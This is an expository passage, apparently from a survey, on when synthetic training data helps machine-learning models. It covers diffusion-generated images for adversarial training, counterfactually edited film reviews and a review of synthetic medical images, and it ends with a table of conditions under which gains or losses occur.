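Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added pictures to the training data from a diffusion model trained only on the same dataset. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 70.7%, 4.6 points above the previous best without outside data. Sastry and colleagues report that DiffAug also improved certified accuracy, which counts only pictures for which a calculation guarantees that no perturbation below a given size can change the answer.

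A generator trained only on the original training set can succeed here because the attacked images lie very close to ordinary ones. The model only has to behave consistently around familiar kinds of input, and the generator can supply many more of those. The result is therefore weak evidence about sparse regions.

### Edited text

People can make a synthetic text example by editing a real one just enough to change its label. For example, the positive review "a wonderful film, though rather long" becomes negative when changed to "a dreadful film, and rather long". A model trained on both versions should learn that the film's length didn't decide the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers edit film reviews in this way. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews failed on the edited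 ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

Later tests on text from other sources gave mixed results. Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The words that editors change are informative, but editors leave other informative words unchanged. If they always swap "wonderful" for "dreadful" and never change "boring", the model may learn to ignore "boring", even though it is a good clue in other reviews. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

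Raghunathan and colleagues found the same problem in linear models, where correctly labelled extra examples improved one coefficient and made another worse. Joshi and He conclude that the edits need to be more varied. Extra training examples helped on both edited reviews and ImageNet-D, and in both cases the test examples came from the same process as the extra training examples.

### Typical gains in medical imaging

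The studies above are mostly by strong groups with large computing budgets, and their results may not be typical. Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025. About three-quarters of them used generative adversarial networks. The median changes from adding synthetic images to real ones were:

| Measure | Median change |
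|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Area under the curve | +4.0% |
| Dice coefficient (overlap of predicted and true outlines) | +1.2% |

Training on synthetic images alone generally did worse than training on real ones, with a median change of −10.2% in the Dice coefficient.

The review rated only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias. Many reported their statistics incompletely, so the medians describe what researchers published and don't estimate an average effect. Researchers are also less likely to publish a generator that made results worse, which would push the medians up. These results also don't measure performance on shifted data. The review calls for rigorous validation on outside data before clinics use such methods. Ktena and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of published studies of medical algorithms test on patients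 from elsewhere or compare such results with those of clinicians.

### Conditions for gains and losses

Results may differ between two studies for many reasons, since the studies use different data, generators and classifiers. A comparison within one experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of what the experimenters changed. The table separates the two kinds of comparison.

| Condition | Result | Varied within an experiment? |
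|---|---|---|
| Source of replacement pictures | At a 40% share, ImageNet-R accuracy was 35.0% with generated and 41.5% with web pictures (Hataya and colleagues) | Yes |
| Share of real pictures replaced | ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 36.7% to 30.0% as the generated share rose to 80% (Hataya and colleagues) | Yes, but the number of real pictures fell at the same time |
| Likeness to the original dataset | Worst-group accuracy was 33.5% with plain prompts and 49.2% with a personalised generator (Liang and colleagues) | Yes |
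| Ordinary augmentation in the baseline | The gain at a new hospital shrank from 48.5% to 3.2% once the baseline included colour changes (Ktena and colleagues) | Yes |
| Origin of the test pictures | The same classifier gained 19.3 points on generated pictures and 4.6 on real ones (Zhang, Pan and colleagues) | Yes |
| Age of the generator | Newer generators gave lower accuracy on real photographs (Adamkiewicz and colleagues) | Yes, but not on a shifted test such as ImageNet-R |
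| Generator's familiarity with the target style | Large gains on clip art and sketches, small ones on quick line drawings (*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*) | No, the styles also differ in other ways |
| Unlabelled target images for the generator | Large gains on skin images with them, smaller gains on X-rays without them (Ktena and colleagues) | No, these are different medical tasks |
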